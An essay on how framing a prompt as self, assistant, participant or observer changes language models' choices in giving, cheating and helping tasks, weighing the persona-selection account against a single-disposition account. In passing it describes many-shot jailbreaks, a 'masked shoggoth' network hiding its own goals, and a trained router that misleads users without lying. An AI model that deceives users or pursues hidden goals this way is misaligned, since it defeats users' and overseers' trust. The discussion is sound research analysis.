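# First-person, third-person and persona framing in eliciting moral choices from language models

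## The ways of asking a language model for a moral choice

Researchers can present a moral choice to a language model in several ways. They can ask the model what it would do, tell it that it is an AI assistant with a task to carry out, give it the part of a human volunteer in an experiment, or describe somebody else's dilemma and ask for a verdict. The frame is the part of the prompt that specifies who is answering or acting. When researchers change the frame but keep the situation the same, the answers about giving money, cheating and helping often differ, and there are competing explanations of why.

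### How developers make a chat model

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict how a text continues, using a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which only continues text. To continue stories and conversations well, it has to model the people in them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a woman asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Few readers would take David's selfish choice as evidence about the network's own ethics.

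A base model can already work as a crude assistant if it is given a text to continue that looks like a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". The second stage, post-training, starts from such dialogues and adjusts the network so that the Assistant's lines are more often helpful and accurate and less often harmful. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank two or more sample texts and training then favours outputs like the ones they ranked higher (Anthropic, *Glossary*). Post-training thus teaches the model to present the Assistant character by default. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares discussing this character's values to discussing Hamlet's psychology, which makes sense even though Hamlet is not real.

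Most chat models also accept a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Roles usually go there. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that even a one-sentence role affects behaviour and tone. Its example is a Python coding assistant, but an experimenter can use the system prompt to tell the model that it is a nurse taking part in a study.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step the network assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and the software draws one of them, so a model may give away $5 on one run and $3 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Lowering it is a poor remedy, because a model that favours one option by only 51 to 49 would then appear to choose it every time. Some models also do not allow it. Anthropic returns an error if the temperature for Claude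 Opus 4.7 or 4.8 is set to a non-default value.

Researchers send the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count the answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat each answer as one draw from a distribution, so a single answer cannot describe the whole distribution. They tested this on classifying borrowers and recommending albums, but the statistics are the same for a moral choice. People who write prompts for a living seem to have reached this view independently. One practitioner in *Beyond One Output* (2026) had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to find rare answers.

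### One situation in five frames

Suppose there is $10 to divide with a stranger. The table gives the same situation in the five frames that matter here.

| Frame | Example prompt | Who acts | Whom the prompt addresses | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | You have $10 and a stranger has nothing. How much do you give the stranger? | "You" | The model, with no role | A choice |
| Assistant | You are an AI assistant. You have $10 and a stranger has nothing. How much do you give the stranger? | An AI assistant | The model, as that assistant | A choice |
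| Participant | You are Maria, a nurse taking part in a study. You have $10 and a stranger has nothing. How much do you give the stranger? | Maria | The model, as Maria | A choice in a role |
| Observer | Maria has $10 and a stranger has nothing. How much should Maria give the stranger? | Maria | The model, as an outside judge | What is right |
| Prediction | People in a study have $10 each and a stranger has nothing. How much do they give the stranger? | People in general | The model, as a forecaster | What to expect |

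It is quite hard to change the frame of a prompt without changing anything else. The word "you" appears in the first three prompts and has a different meaning in each. In the self frame, it could mean the network, the Assistant, or the generic "you" of a quiz question. In the assistant frame, it clearly means an AI assistant, but an assistant has no evident use for $10 and gives up little by handing it over. In a variant of this frame, the assistant divides the money on behalf of a user, so any generosity is at the user's expense. The participant frame gives the choice to a person who can use the money, a nurse called Maria, but it also invites the model to write what she would probably do, which is close to a prediction. In the observer frame, an experimenter can ask either which split Maria should choose or which split the model prefers for her.

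The self frame and the assistant frame are hard to separate in practice. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models a version of this task. The user message told the model that it had $10 to distribute between itself and a participant, which reads like a self frame. But the default system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", which makes the prompt as a whole an assistant frame. The study also ran the task with an empty system prompt, which is a self frame, although even then post-training has already made the Assistant the default speaker.

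Papers also use "first person" to mean different things, so a result about "first-person prompting" is hard to interpret without seeing the prompt. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a story about what to tell someone whose cake one has just tasted. It calls the version in which a user asks "What should I say?" "first person", and the version that addresses the model as "you" "second person". In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), a first-person prompt tells the model to imagine being either the narrator of a dilemma or the narrator's opponent. GPT-4o's average moral judgment score was 3.30 as the narrator, 1.82 as the opponent and 2.72 in the third person. In *ABHBench* (2026), the first person is an android that has to act. The same paper notes that most existing moral benchmarks use the observer frame, with short texts about what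 some human did.

### Giving, cheating and helping

The standard task for studying giving is the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to a second player, who cannot refuse or retaliate. A gift therefore cannot be a tactic to avoid rejection. People on average give away about 28% of the money. The language-model version is a prompt like those in the table. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral wordings of it and ran each ten times, so that the result would not depend on a single phrasing.

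Most of the work on cheating descends from a die-roll experiment in *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008). Participants roll a die in private and report the number. The payment equals the number reported, except that a six pays nothing (rules as restated by Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026, in *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*). Nobody can catch an individual liar, because a person who reports a five may well have rolled one. Lying can be detected across the group, however, because a fair die shows each face one time in six. The actual reports contained too many fours and fives and too few ones and sixes.

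In the journal version, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) estimated that about 20% of inexperienced participants lied as much as they could and 39% were fully honest. Many of the rest lied but did not report the best-paid number. A six earns nothing, so anyone who reports one is presumably telling the truth. Honest people roll a six one time in six, so multiplying the share of sixes by six gives an estimate of the honest share. An honest share of 39% means that about 6.5% of the reports were sixes, compared with the 16.7% expected from a fair die.

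A language model has no die to roll, so in a die-roll task the experimenter has to write the roll into the prompt or let the model make one up. If the roll is in the prompt, the experimenter can see every lie. Human participants in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* also reported rolls that the experimenter could check. They saw ten rolls on a computer screen and earned from 1 to 6 cents for each number they reported. People tend to report more honestly in this version than with a die that only they can see, so a comparison between models and people should use the human figures for the matching version.

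There is no standard task for studying helping. Some tasks involve reporting a wrong, and others involve aiding a victim at one's own expense. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), someone witnesses an offence, such as a shove in a hallway or a beating that breaks bones, by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The question is whether to report it. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each participant £20 and told them that another volunteer was due to receive 20 painful electric shocks. For each shock, the participant could pay part of £1 to weaken it or the full £1 to cancel it. At the end, a random multiplier could increase the remaining money to as much as £200.

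### Judging, predicting and acting

When researchers give these tasks to a language model, its "choice" is text about a hypothetical case, and usually no money changes hands and nobody gets hurt. *TPvG* (2026), a set of moral decision tasks for language models, treats the outputs as responses to particular text formats and explicitly not as evidence of moral agency or concern. The same reading seems right for the other experiments of this kind.

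People's hypothetical and real choices can differ greatly. In the shock experiment, the 20 participants who believed the shocks were real kept £12.52 of their £20 on average, and every one of them kept something. A separate group of 26 read a description of the same situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average, with only 7% saying they would keep anything. FeldmanHall and colleagues also asked 88 other people to predict the outcome, and 74% wrongly expected participants to keep less when the shocks were real.

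The groups were small, and their tasks differed. The real group made 20 decisions while watching video they believed was live (it was prerecorded), whereas the hypothetical group read only a paragraph of text. In a follow-up, adding context to the hypothetical version moved people's answers progressively closer to the real ones. So some of the gap came from the thin description, and a typical prompt to a language model is just as thin. The experiment also gives a reason not to treat every difference between frames as a malfunction, since what people predict, what they say they would do and what they do can differ too.

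Psychologists distinguish injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of, from descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do. The two can differ, as when most drivers speed on a road but agree that nobody should. The whistleblower study in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* tests both by asking different questions about the same story. "Is it right to report it?" elicits the injunctive norm, "Do people report it?" elicits the descriptive norm, and "Do you report it?" elicits what psychologists call a behavioural intention.

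In one case, the witness's best friend commits a burglary. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right, citing harm and justice, but that people do not do so, out of loyalty. Both answers can be correct. The "you" question is the odd one because it asks about the model itself, while the story begins "Someone witnesses" and never places the model at the scene.

### Measuring a framing effect

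A framing effect is the difference in the rate of a choice between two frames of the same situation. In the whistleblower study, the rate is the share of answers that favour reporting. If a model favours reporting in 90 of 100 runs under the self frame and in 60 of 100 under the participant frame, the framing effect is 30 percentage points.

Random variation between runs could account for some of this difference. With 100 runs per frame, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a 30-point gap is far larger than chance would produce. With ten runs per frame, and results of nine and six, the standard error is about 18 points, and the same gap provides very little evidence of a framing effect. A framing effect also has to exceed the noise floor, which is how often a choice changes when the wording changes but the meaning and the frame do not.

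When the choice is how to divide money, comparing averages can miss a change. A dictator who always gives $5 has the same average gift as one who gives $10 half the time and nothing otherwise. One can instead compare how often a specific choice is made, such as giving at least half. One can also compare the whole spread of answers using the total variation distance, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino do. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two frames in the proportion of each possible answer. It runs from 0 for identical spreads to 1 for spreads with no answer in common, so the two dictators are at a distance of 1. For a yes-or-no choice, it equals the size of the framing effect.

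There are three rival explanations of framing effects. The first builds on Marks and colleagues' account and holds that answers differ because each frame calls up a different simulated character. The second is that a single disposition produces the answers under every frame, whatever name or role the prompt assigns. The third is that the wording itself causes most of the effect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) supports this third view, since it found that the way of asking affected the verdict even when the underlying conflict stayed the same.

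## The view that each framing calls up a different character

Suppose a model gives a stranger half of the $10 when the prompt describes it as an AI assistant, and about a quarter when the prompt describes it as Maria, a nurse. Holders of the character view see no inconsistency in this. They think each prompt made a different character, the Assistant or Maria, likely to be speaking, and two characters may well differ about money. The view began as an account of base models, and its holders later extended it to chat models, where it is harder to defend.

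### Simulators and role-play

The blog Astral Codex Ten summarises an older scheme that sorts possible AI systems into agents, which pursue a goal; genies, which follow orders; and oracles, which answer questions. In *Simulators*, janus (2022) argued that models like GPT-3 are none of these. They learned to predict text written by people with incompatible aims, and janus argued that the result is a simulator, which continues whatever situation the prompt describes. janus called the people in the text "simulacra" and attributed any goals to them.

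The essay compares the network to the laws of physics. A failed exam reflects on the student and not on the laws of physics, since another student passes under the same laws. Likewise, David's lukewarm reference reflects only on David, and the same network would just as readily continue a story about a generous colleague. The general claim, which janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence up to the limit of the model's own power.

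janus sees no evidence for the further hypothesis that an actor behind the characters wants to play each part well. An agent that wanted to predict text accurately should try to make the text easier to predict, but nothing in GPT's training encourages this, because the network is never trained on the consequences of its own output. This argument covers only pre-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the network's output, so chat models need a separate argument.

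*Simulators* contains no experiment on this point, but Andreas (2022) ran a small one in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He invented an encyclopedia in which every article had a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and a third believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling the authors. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. Most of the articles were therefore coherent, although the network's output as a whole was not. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth proposition of an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network wrote like that type 89% of the time.

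The encyclopedia was built as a mixture of authors, so the result shows that a network can recover this structure where it exists, but real text is messier. Andreas also gives an example closer to a framing experiment, using a version of GPT-3. Pat watches somebody drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If the prompt says Pat is a physicist, the model writes that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. If it says Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model writes that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and adds that this is wrong. One clause about Pat changed Pat's prediction, although the model had the physics right both times.

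Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that a model need not settle on one character at the start. It keeps many open and narrows them down as the conversation proceeds. They compare it to someone who plays twenty questions without choosing an object and only makes each answer fit the earlier ones. When a model plays the game and the user regenerates the final reveal, it sometimes names a different object. In experiments on giving, a prompt that asks for a number straight away therefore draws on the whole range of characters, whereas one that asks for reasons first lets the opening sentences narrow the range before the model gives a number.

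Shanahan and colleagues conclude that language models role-play "all the way down". They argue that there is no authentic voice underneath and that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own. However, they focus on the base model.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend this picture to chat models with what they call the persona selection model. They do not claim that its component ideas are new. In this model, pre-training gives the network a distribution over characters, including many hypotheses about whether the "Assistant" in a dialogue is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then acts as evidence about the Assistant, so reinforcing an answer adds weight to hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given it and reduces the weight of those under which it would have done the opposite.

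This is Bayesian updating, and it can work quickly. In a made-up example, suppose the network starts with equal weight on an honest Assistant and a manipulative one. Training reinforces an answer that the honest one would give 90% of the time and the manipulative one 30% of the time. The weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.3, so the honest Assistant has 75% of the weight. A second example of the same kind raises it to 90%.

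Post-training need not put all the probability on one character, so the model still has a distribution over characters, and the prompt is still evidence about which one is speaking. Marks and colleagues use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests. The examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant agrees to everything. A frame is the same kind of evidence, but much weaker. One predicts the model's answer by asking what the character would do.

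As formally stated, the model covers versions of the Assistant. Applying it to Maria also requires the older simulator idea that the network can still present characters other than the Assistant. One of the main disputes is over how easily a chat model does this.

### The choice as a mixture

The view has a simple mathematical form:

P(choice given frame) = sum over characters of P(character given frame) × P(choice given character)

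The first factor is the weight of each character under the frame, and the second is how that character chooses. The average choice under a frame is likewise the weighted average of the characters' choices. Suppose there are only two characters, an Assistant who gives away 50% of the money and a human participant who gives 28%. In the assistant frame, the Assistant has a weight of 0.95 and the participant 0.05, so the average gift is 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 28 = 48.9%. In the participant frame, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and the average falls to 34.6%.

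The 14.3-point difference equals the shift in weight, 0.65, times the 22-point gap between the characters. A framing effect can therefore be small either because the frame barely shifted the weights or because the characters make similar choices. Since every average is a mixture of these two characters, no frame can produce one above 50% or below 28%. If the Assistant gives exactly half every time, at least 30% of the answers in the participant frame should be exactly $5, which an experimenter can check in the individual runs.

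Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write a similar formula for base models, with an integral over all possible speakers and their states of mind. Their version is looser in that it lets the context affect what a given speaker writes as well as who the speaker is. That is more realistic, because the same person can answer two wordings of a question differently. But the looser formula can fit any effect of wording, so it cannot distinguish the character view from its rivals, which makes the simple formula more useful to test.

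Kang and colleagues also point out that a short description never picks out one person. "Maria, a nurse" fits many nurses, some of them generous. The model may fill in different details on two runs and choose different gifts. The researchers regard this as sampling from the people who fit the description rather than as an error. They recommend using a long life story to hold the character fixed.

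They are much less optimistic about chat models. Developers want a consistent voice, so post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of context, though goals can still vary with it. In the example, the participant frame might lower the Assistant's weight only to 0.8. The average gift would then be 45.6%, and the framing effect would shrink from 14.3 points to 3.3.

Their evidence comes from seven pairs of base and chat models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, that continued real conversations in place of the human user. The base models assigned roughly similar probabilities to their own output and to the humans' actual words. The chat models were prompted to simulate the user, but assigned much higher probability to their own output than to the humans' words. This suggests that chat models keep the Assistant's manner when assigned another role. It is weaker evidence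 about their choices, since a model could write like an assistant and still divide $10 as a nurse would.

### What the view predicts

If the character view is right, framing effects should be large wherever the characters differ and the prompt makes clear who is speaking. The effects should also depend on the character described, so replacing the nurse with a loan shark should make the gift smaller, while paraphrasing the nurse's description should change it very little.

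The effects should also extend to traits that the prompt never mentions. A model that answers as Maria should differ from the Assistant in how it cheats and what it knows, as well as in what it gives. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and also began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For instance, it said that the United States had 38 states. Bird names have no bearing on the number of states, except that archaic ones are good evidence of when the speaker lived.

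The results in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) only partly fit these predictions. The researchers compared prompts that differed in one attribute of the persona, such as high or low tolerance for risk, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between two answers. They tested 57 attributes on seven pairs of small open models, each pair being one model before and after post-training. Post-training changed the size of the effects unevenly but generally kept their direction, as one would expect if the characters date from pre-training.

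Rewording was a bigger problem. In all six trained models tested, relationships fitted under one wording predicted answers under another less well than relationships fitted afresh to the new wording. Changing the examples in the prompt or the persona's country often hurt predictions less. Someone who holds the character view can reply that some of the new wordings also changed the perspective from which the model answered, and that these models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even so, if a short description reliably called up the same character, its effects should have survived rewording better than they did.

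The view is also hard to test because nobody observes the weights directly, so almost any pair of averages can be fitted afterwards by some choice of characters and weights. The bird-name case has the same weakness, because the explanation came after the result. A fair test would fix the characters first, for example by measuring what the model gives when it plays a fully described Maria, and then predict the answers in an untried frame.

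### Whether the characters account for everything

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. Anthropic is confident that the persona selection model is an important part of the explanation, but less confident that it is complete or will remain accurate.

The proposed possibilities range from the "masked shoggoth" to the "operating system". The masked shoggoth is an alien creature wearing a friendly mask, meaning that the network has goals of its own and presents the Assistant only because that serves them. In the operating system view, the network has no goals at all and runs characters as a computer runs programs. The "router" view falls between these, with a simple mechanism, learned in post-training, that selects which character to present.

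Their example of a router has two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a lying version of Alice or switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial is sincere, so the system misleads the user without any character lying. If chat models contain routers, a framing effect could depend on both the character the prompt describes and the one post-training rewarded in similar situations.

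One argument for the operating system view is that the network already has characters that can pursue goals, and reusing one is an easier way to fit the post-training data than building a new source of goals. This argument is stronger if post-training mostly draws out existing abilities, but the evidence on that is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and Donoway and colleagues (2025), whose small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. Behaviour outside the chat format also supports the view. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue markers, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a programming notebook file. A hidden planner with stable goals would presumably have shown some sign of them there.

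A coin-flip experiment points in the other direction. In a message to the model, a user promises a harmless probability problem if the coin lands heads, or a request for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the user announces the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time, while its base model typically put each near 50% across variants of the experiment. The Assistant's preference thus influenced the user's words.

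Dumas suggests that the Assistant character steers the text even outside its own turn. Marks and colleagues list other readings. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences as its own, or it may have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Or there may be leakage, where post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in every character. Leakage would shrink the framing effect even if the prompt moved the weights as much as before, because Maria would have some of the Assistant's generosity and give more than a real nurse would.

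They expect that much more post-training would leave more room for goals outside any character, but they had not noticed the model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic. It grants that selecting a persona has worked well so far, but argues that persona theory already doesn't fully explain how AI behaves.

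### Whether the values belong to the network or the character

According to janus and to Shanahan and colleagues, only characters have values, so it is a mistake to ask what the network values. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which thing, if any, should count as the individual with the beliefs and desires. The network as a whole is a poor candidate because it behaves so differently across conversations. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one machine serves many conversations at once and a single conversation can move between data centres.

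They find three candidates plausible. One is the virtual instance, the network as it runs in a single conversation. The argument for it is that the network carries forward information, computed from earlier text, that is not in the transcript. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, for example, it can represent "rabbit" as the last word of the second line before it begins that line.

Another candidate is the instance-persona, the part of a conversation during which one character is active. On this view, if a long conversation turns a helpful assistant into a character that claims to be conscious, two individuals have appeared, one after the other. One objection comes from the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his skull. Most people think he survived as the same man. Beckmann and Butlin reply that bodily continuity matters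 less for a language model, but they concede that the new character keeps access to everything the old one had processed, which counts against the claim that it is a new individual.

The last candidate is the model-persona, a character together with the machinery that produces it in every conversation. This view fits the reaction of a user who loses an account, gets the same character from the same model again, and feels that an old friend has returned. Its drawback is that this individual has no memory linking its conversations and can hold contradictory beliefs in two of them at once.

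The choice between the virtual-instance and model-persona views affects how to interpret repeated runs. Suppose an experimenter gives the Assistant the dictator game in 100 separate conversations. On the virtual-instance view, 100 individuals each answered once, whereas on the model-persona view one individual answered 100 times. Variation in the amounts given therefore indicates indecision only if the model-persona view is right.

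It is also unclear whether Maria is a separate character in the relevant sense. Beckmann and Butlin reserve "persona" for a stable profile that a model returns to across contexts, such as the helpful assistant or the "evil" character that some kinds of narrow training bring out. Preferences do seem to depend on the character for these personas. They cite *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, in which Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found an internal signal that tracks liking for creative writing in the default Assistant and for phishing emails in the evil persona.

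Many assigned roles are shallower than a persona. A model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona, and Berczi and Kim (2026) found that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a more deeply induced Voldemort does not. A one-line prompt about a nurse probably creates a shallow role, so the Assistant may still be the one dividing the money, and the gift could change because the Assistant is guessing what a nurse would do.

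## The view that one disposition answers under every framing

On this view, the same disposition determines a model's choice under every framing. When a prompt asks the model to divide $10 as Maria, the Assistant is still making the choice, and the role changes little more than the manner of the answer. A model that gives half as an assistant should therefore give close to half as Maria. If the amounts differ, the role has influenced the Assistant's choice without changing its underlying disposition.

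This view has a strong version and a modest one. In the strong version, the network has its own preferences and every character is a mask over them, as in the "masked shoggoth" picture that Marks and colleagues discuss. In the modest version, the network has no preferences apart from those of its characters, but post-training has made the Assistant so dominant that its disposition persists in whatever role the prompt assigns. Dumas interprets the coin-flip experiment in roughly this second way.

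Experiments on base models could in principle distinguish the two versions of this view. If the network formed its preferences in pre-training, a base model should already have them. If the preferences belong to the Assistant, they cannot affect how a base model plays a persona such as Maria, because the model has had no post-training. (This test would not detect preferences that the network itself acquired during post-training.) Framing experiments on chat models can hardly distinguish the two versions, because both predict that framing has small effects and that the model will deviate from every role's description towards what it does with no role. For example, a model that is generous by default should play misers as too generous.

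### The argument from coherent preferences

The best-known argument for the strong version comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed these to 23 models two at a time, in both orders, and asked which the model would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, drawn from a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The chance of preferring x to y is then

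P(x over y) = Φ((mean of x − mean of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fit, the more the model's choices look like those of an agent with one ranking of outcomes.

The fit improved with model size. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. These models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, so the ranking carried over to a different way of asking. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models.

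This is good evidence that large models do not answer such questions haphazardly. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of framing, because the main results all come from the self frame. The Assistant could have one coherent ranking and Maria another. The study's work on politics supports this possibility. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, and their preferences over 150 policy proposals spread out from left to right. One network therefore produced many rankings, depending on whom the prompt named.

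A stable disposition also does not require a complete ranking. A model could be firmly disposed to give half and have no settled view about parrots. The traditional argument for a complete ranking is that an agent without coherent preferences can accept a series of trades that together lose it money. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that such arguments are weaker than AI alignment researchers have often presumed, and cites a choice rule from Petersen (2023) that protects agents with incomplete preferences from these losses.

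*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tests this view more directly by looking inside the network. The researchers fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to predict which of two tasks the default Assistant would choose. They then applied the same probe while Gemma-3-27B played other characters. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that had picked up only the Assistant's preferences should have done about that badly at predicting them. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, which is low but has the right sign. The researchers also added the probe's direction to the network's activity on the text of one task and subtracted it on the other. Averaged over six personas, the model chose the first task about 95% of the time, and about 5% of the time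 when the signs were reversed.

The characters seem to share some of the mechanism for weighing options but put different values on them. The researchers looked for a set of preferences that stayed the same whoever was speaking and found no clear sign of one, which counts against the strong version of the view, at least for this model. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, nothing carried over between the default Assistant and a sadist created by further training, which is even harder to reconcile with a single agent behind all the characters. The modest version is largely unaffected, since a probe can track Maria's preferences even if the Assistant has already softened them.

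### The choice as a product

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, give a formula that suits the modest version. ANIMASK is a system in which language models play the characters of a story. The formula is

P(action given persona) ∝ persona's call for the action × model's willingness to take it

The persona's call is how strongly the character's description supports the action. The willingness belongs to the model and is the same for every persona in that situation. The sign ∝ means that the two numbers are multiplied for each action and the results are scaled to add up to 100%.

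Suppose Maria can keep all of the $10, give $2.50 or give half. In the invented numbers below, her description favours keeping the money and the model favours giving half. The last row shows what the character view's formula gives if a selfish character and a generous one each have half the weight.

| | Keep all | Give some | Give half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona's call | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model's willingness | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
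| The two multiplied | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Product, scaled | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| Even mixture | 35% | 30% | 35% |

Both formulas give an average gift of $2.50, so averages alone cannot distinguish them, but their distributions differ in shape. The product peaks in the middle because "give some" is the only option for which neither factor is very low. The mixture peaks at both ends because either the selfish character or the generous one answers on each run. With 100 runs, the standard error on the middle share is about 5 points, so an experimenter could usually detect the difference between 43% and 30%.

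A mixture keeps each option's share between the two characters' own shares, as it does with averages, but a product can push a share outside that range. Here "give some" reaches 43%, although each factor alone gives it only 30%. In a product, either factor can also rule out an option. If the model's willingness to keep everything were zero, no description of Maria could make her do it, while the even mixture would still produce that choice at least 30% of the time.

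Like the mixture, the product formula can fit almost any result afterwards, because the persona's call cannot be measured separately. An experimenter can estimate the model's willingness by removing the persona, but cannot run the persona without a model. A stricter test compares two personas across two models. For example, the odds of giving half rather than nothing under one model might be 3 to 1 for a nurse and 1 to 1 for a loan shark. If the loan shark's odds under a second model are 1 to 2, the formula implies that the nurse's are 3 to 2, because each model's willingness cancels out of the ratio between the two characters' odds. Zhang and colleagues use the formula to interpret their counts but do not test it this way.

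### Removing the persona in the middle of a story

Their experiment uses 40 stories that the models had not memorised: 20 English short stories from 2026 magazines and 20 unpublished scripts for Chinese short dramas. Each story stops between 50% and 70% of the way through. A language model turns the text up to that point into a description of the world and a card for each main character that lists traits, values, relationships, memories and private knowledge. One model, the actor, then plays all the main characters from there, while other models run the setting and decide when the story has ended. Six models each replayed all 40 stories as the actor: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus.

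A judge model went through the replays and found 3,846 decision points, where a character made a choice with consequences. At each one, the researchers reran the same moment with the card replaced by a single sentence telling the model that it was a character in this story. The judge then placed actions on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushes:

- yield, to give way or drop a claim;
- hold, to wait or keep to routine;
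- press, to pursue a goal by ordinary means such as asking or negotiating;
- oppose, to refuse, accuse or make demands openly;
- cross, to use force, threats, coercion, theft or deception, or to break a rule.

For each decision point, the judge recorded the step the character took, the step the model took without the card, and the step the card called for. It could add one neighbouring step if the card clearly supported that too. The judge decided what the card called for without seeing the action.

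In one story, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, want to be paid and leave, but the lady of the manor orders them into separate rooms. Caspar's persona card lists solidarity as a value, and the judge decided that this called for him to oppose the lady. The persona changed the choice. Caspar refused to leave Nell when the card was included, but without it he walked towards the room as directed while looking for exits, which counts as "press".

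The researchers also interviewed the characters during the replays to check that the actor model had not lost the persona. They excluded characters who failed, which left 2,824 decision points. At about 75% of these, the model's choice without the card already fell within what the card supported. The character acted within that range at 80% to 86% of points, depending on the actor, but much of this agreement needed no persona. The persona changed the outcome at 7% of points with Gemini as the actor and 16% to 18% with the other five, counting only points where the character followed the card and the model without it took a different step.

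Doing well in the interview did not predict that a persona would have a large effect on the model's choices. The card for Lady Isolde, the owner of the manor, puts her supremacy above any moral restraint. In the replay with Claude, she affirmed this perfectly at every interview, but when her card called for force, she chose something more cautious, as did the model without the card. Across all characters, the correlation between the interview score for traits and the persona's effect on choices ranged from −0.22 to +0.09, depending on the actor.

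Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who the character is, while the model limits how far the character will go. The replays also seemed to share a tendency to leave the conflict unresolved. The human writers resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 original stories, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. The most common ending was a standstill in which everyone kept their goals and waited. GPT's replays without any cards deviated from the originals in the same direction, and somewhat further on two of the four measures.

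This fits a cautious disposition that shows through every role. But the same GPT model ran the setting in every replay, and part of the shared tendency may come from that model. Each replay also ended after two consecutive rounds without material change. Each story had only one human ending for comparison, and another author might have left more of the stories open.

### How much of the default is the model's own

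The study's strongest evidence for a single disposition is that the default agrees with the persona at three-quarters of the points, but this evidence depends on what "default" means. Removing the card leaves the character's name, location and memories of events, along with the story so far, which the model wrote with the card in place. Sela, for example, is a shopkeeper's daughter in a town short of water, and she remembers carrying free water to poor households and being chased away for stealing fruit. A model that reads this has little need of the card to infer that she is bold and cares about the poor.

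The interviews suggest that models do work out who a character is without a card. In the GPT replays that never used cards, the researchers still graded the characters against them. The characters scored about 79 out of 100 on knowledge, relationships and traits, compared with 91 to 96 for the same model with cards. On the character view, the "default" is partly a second portrait of Sela based on different evidence, so its agreement with the first is unsurprising.

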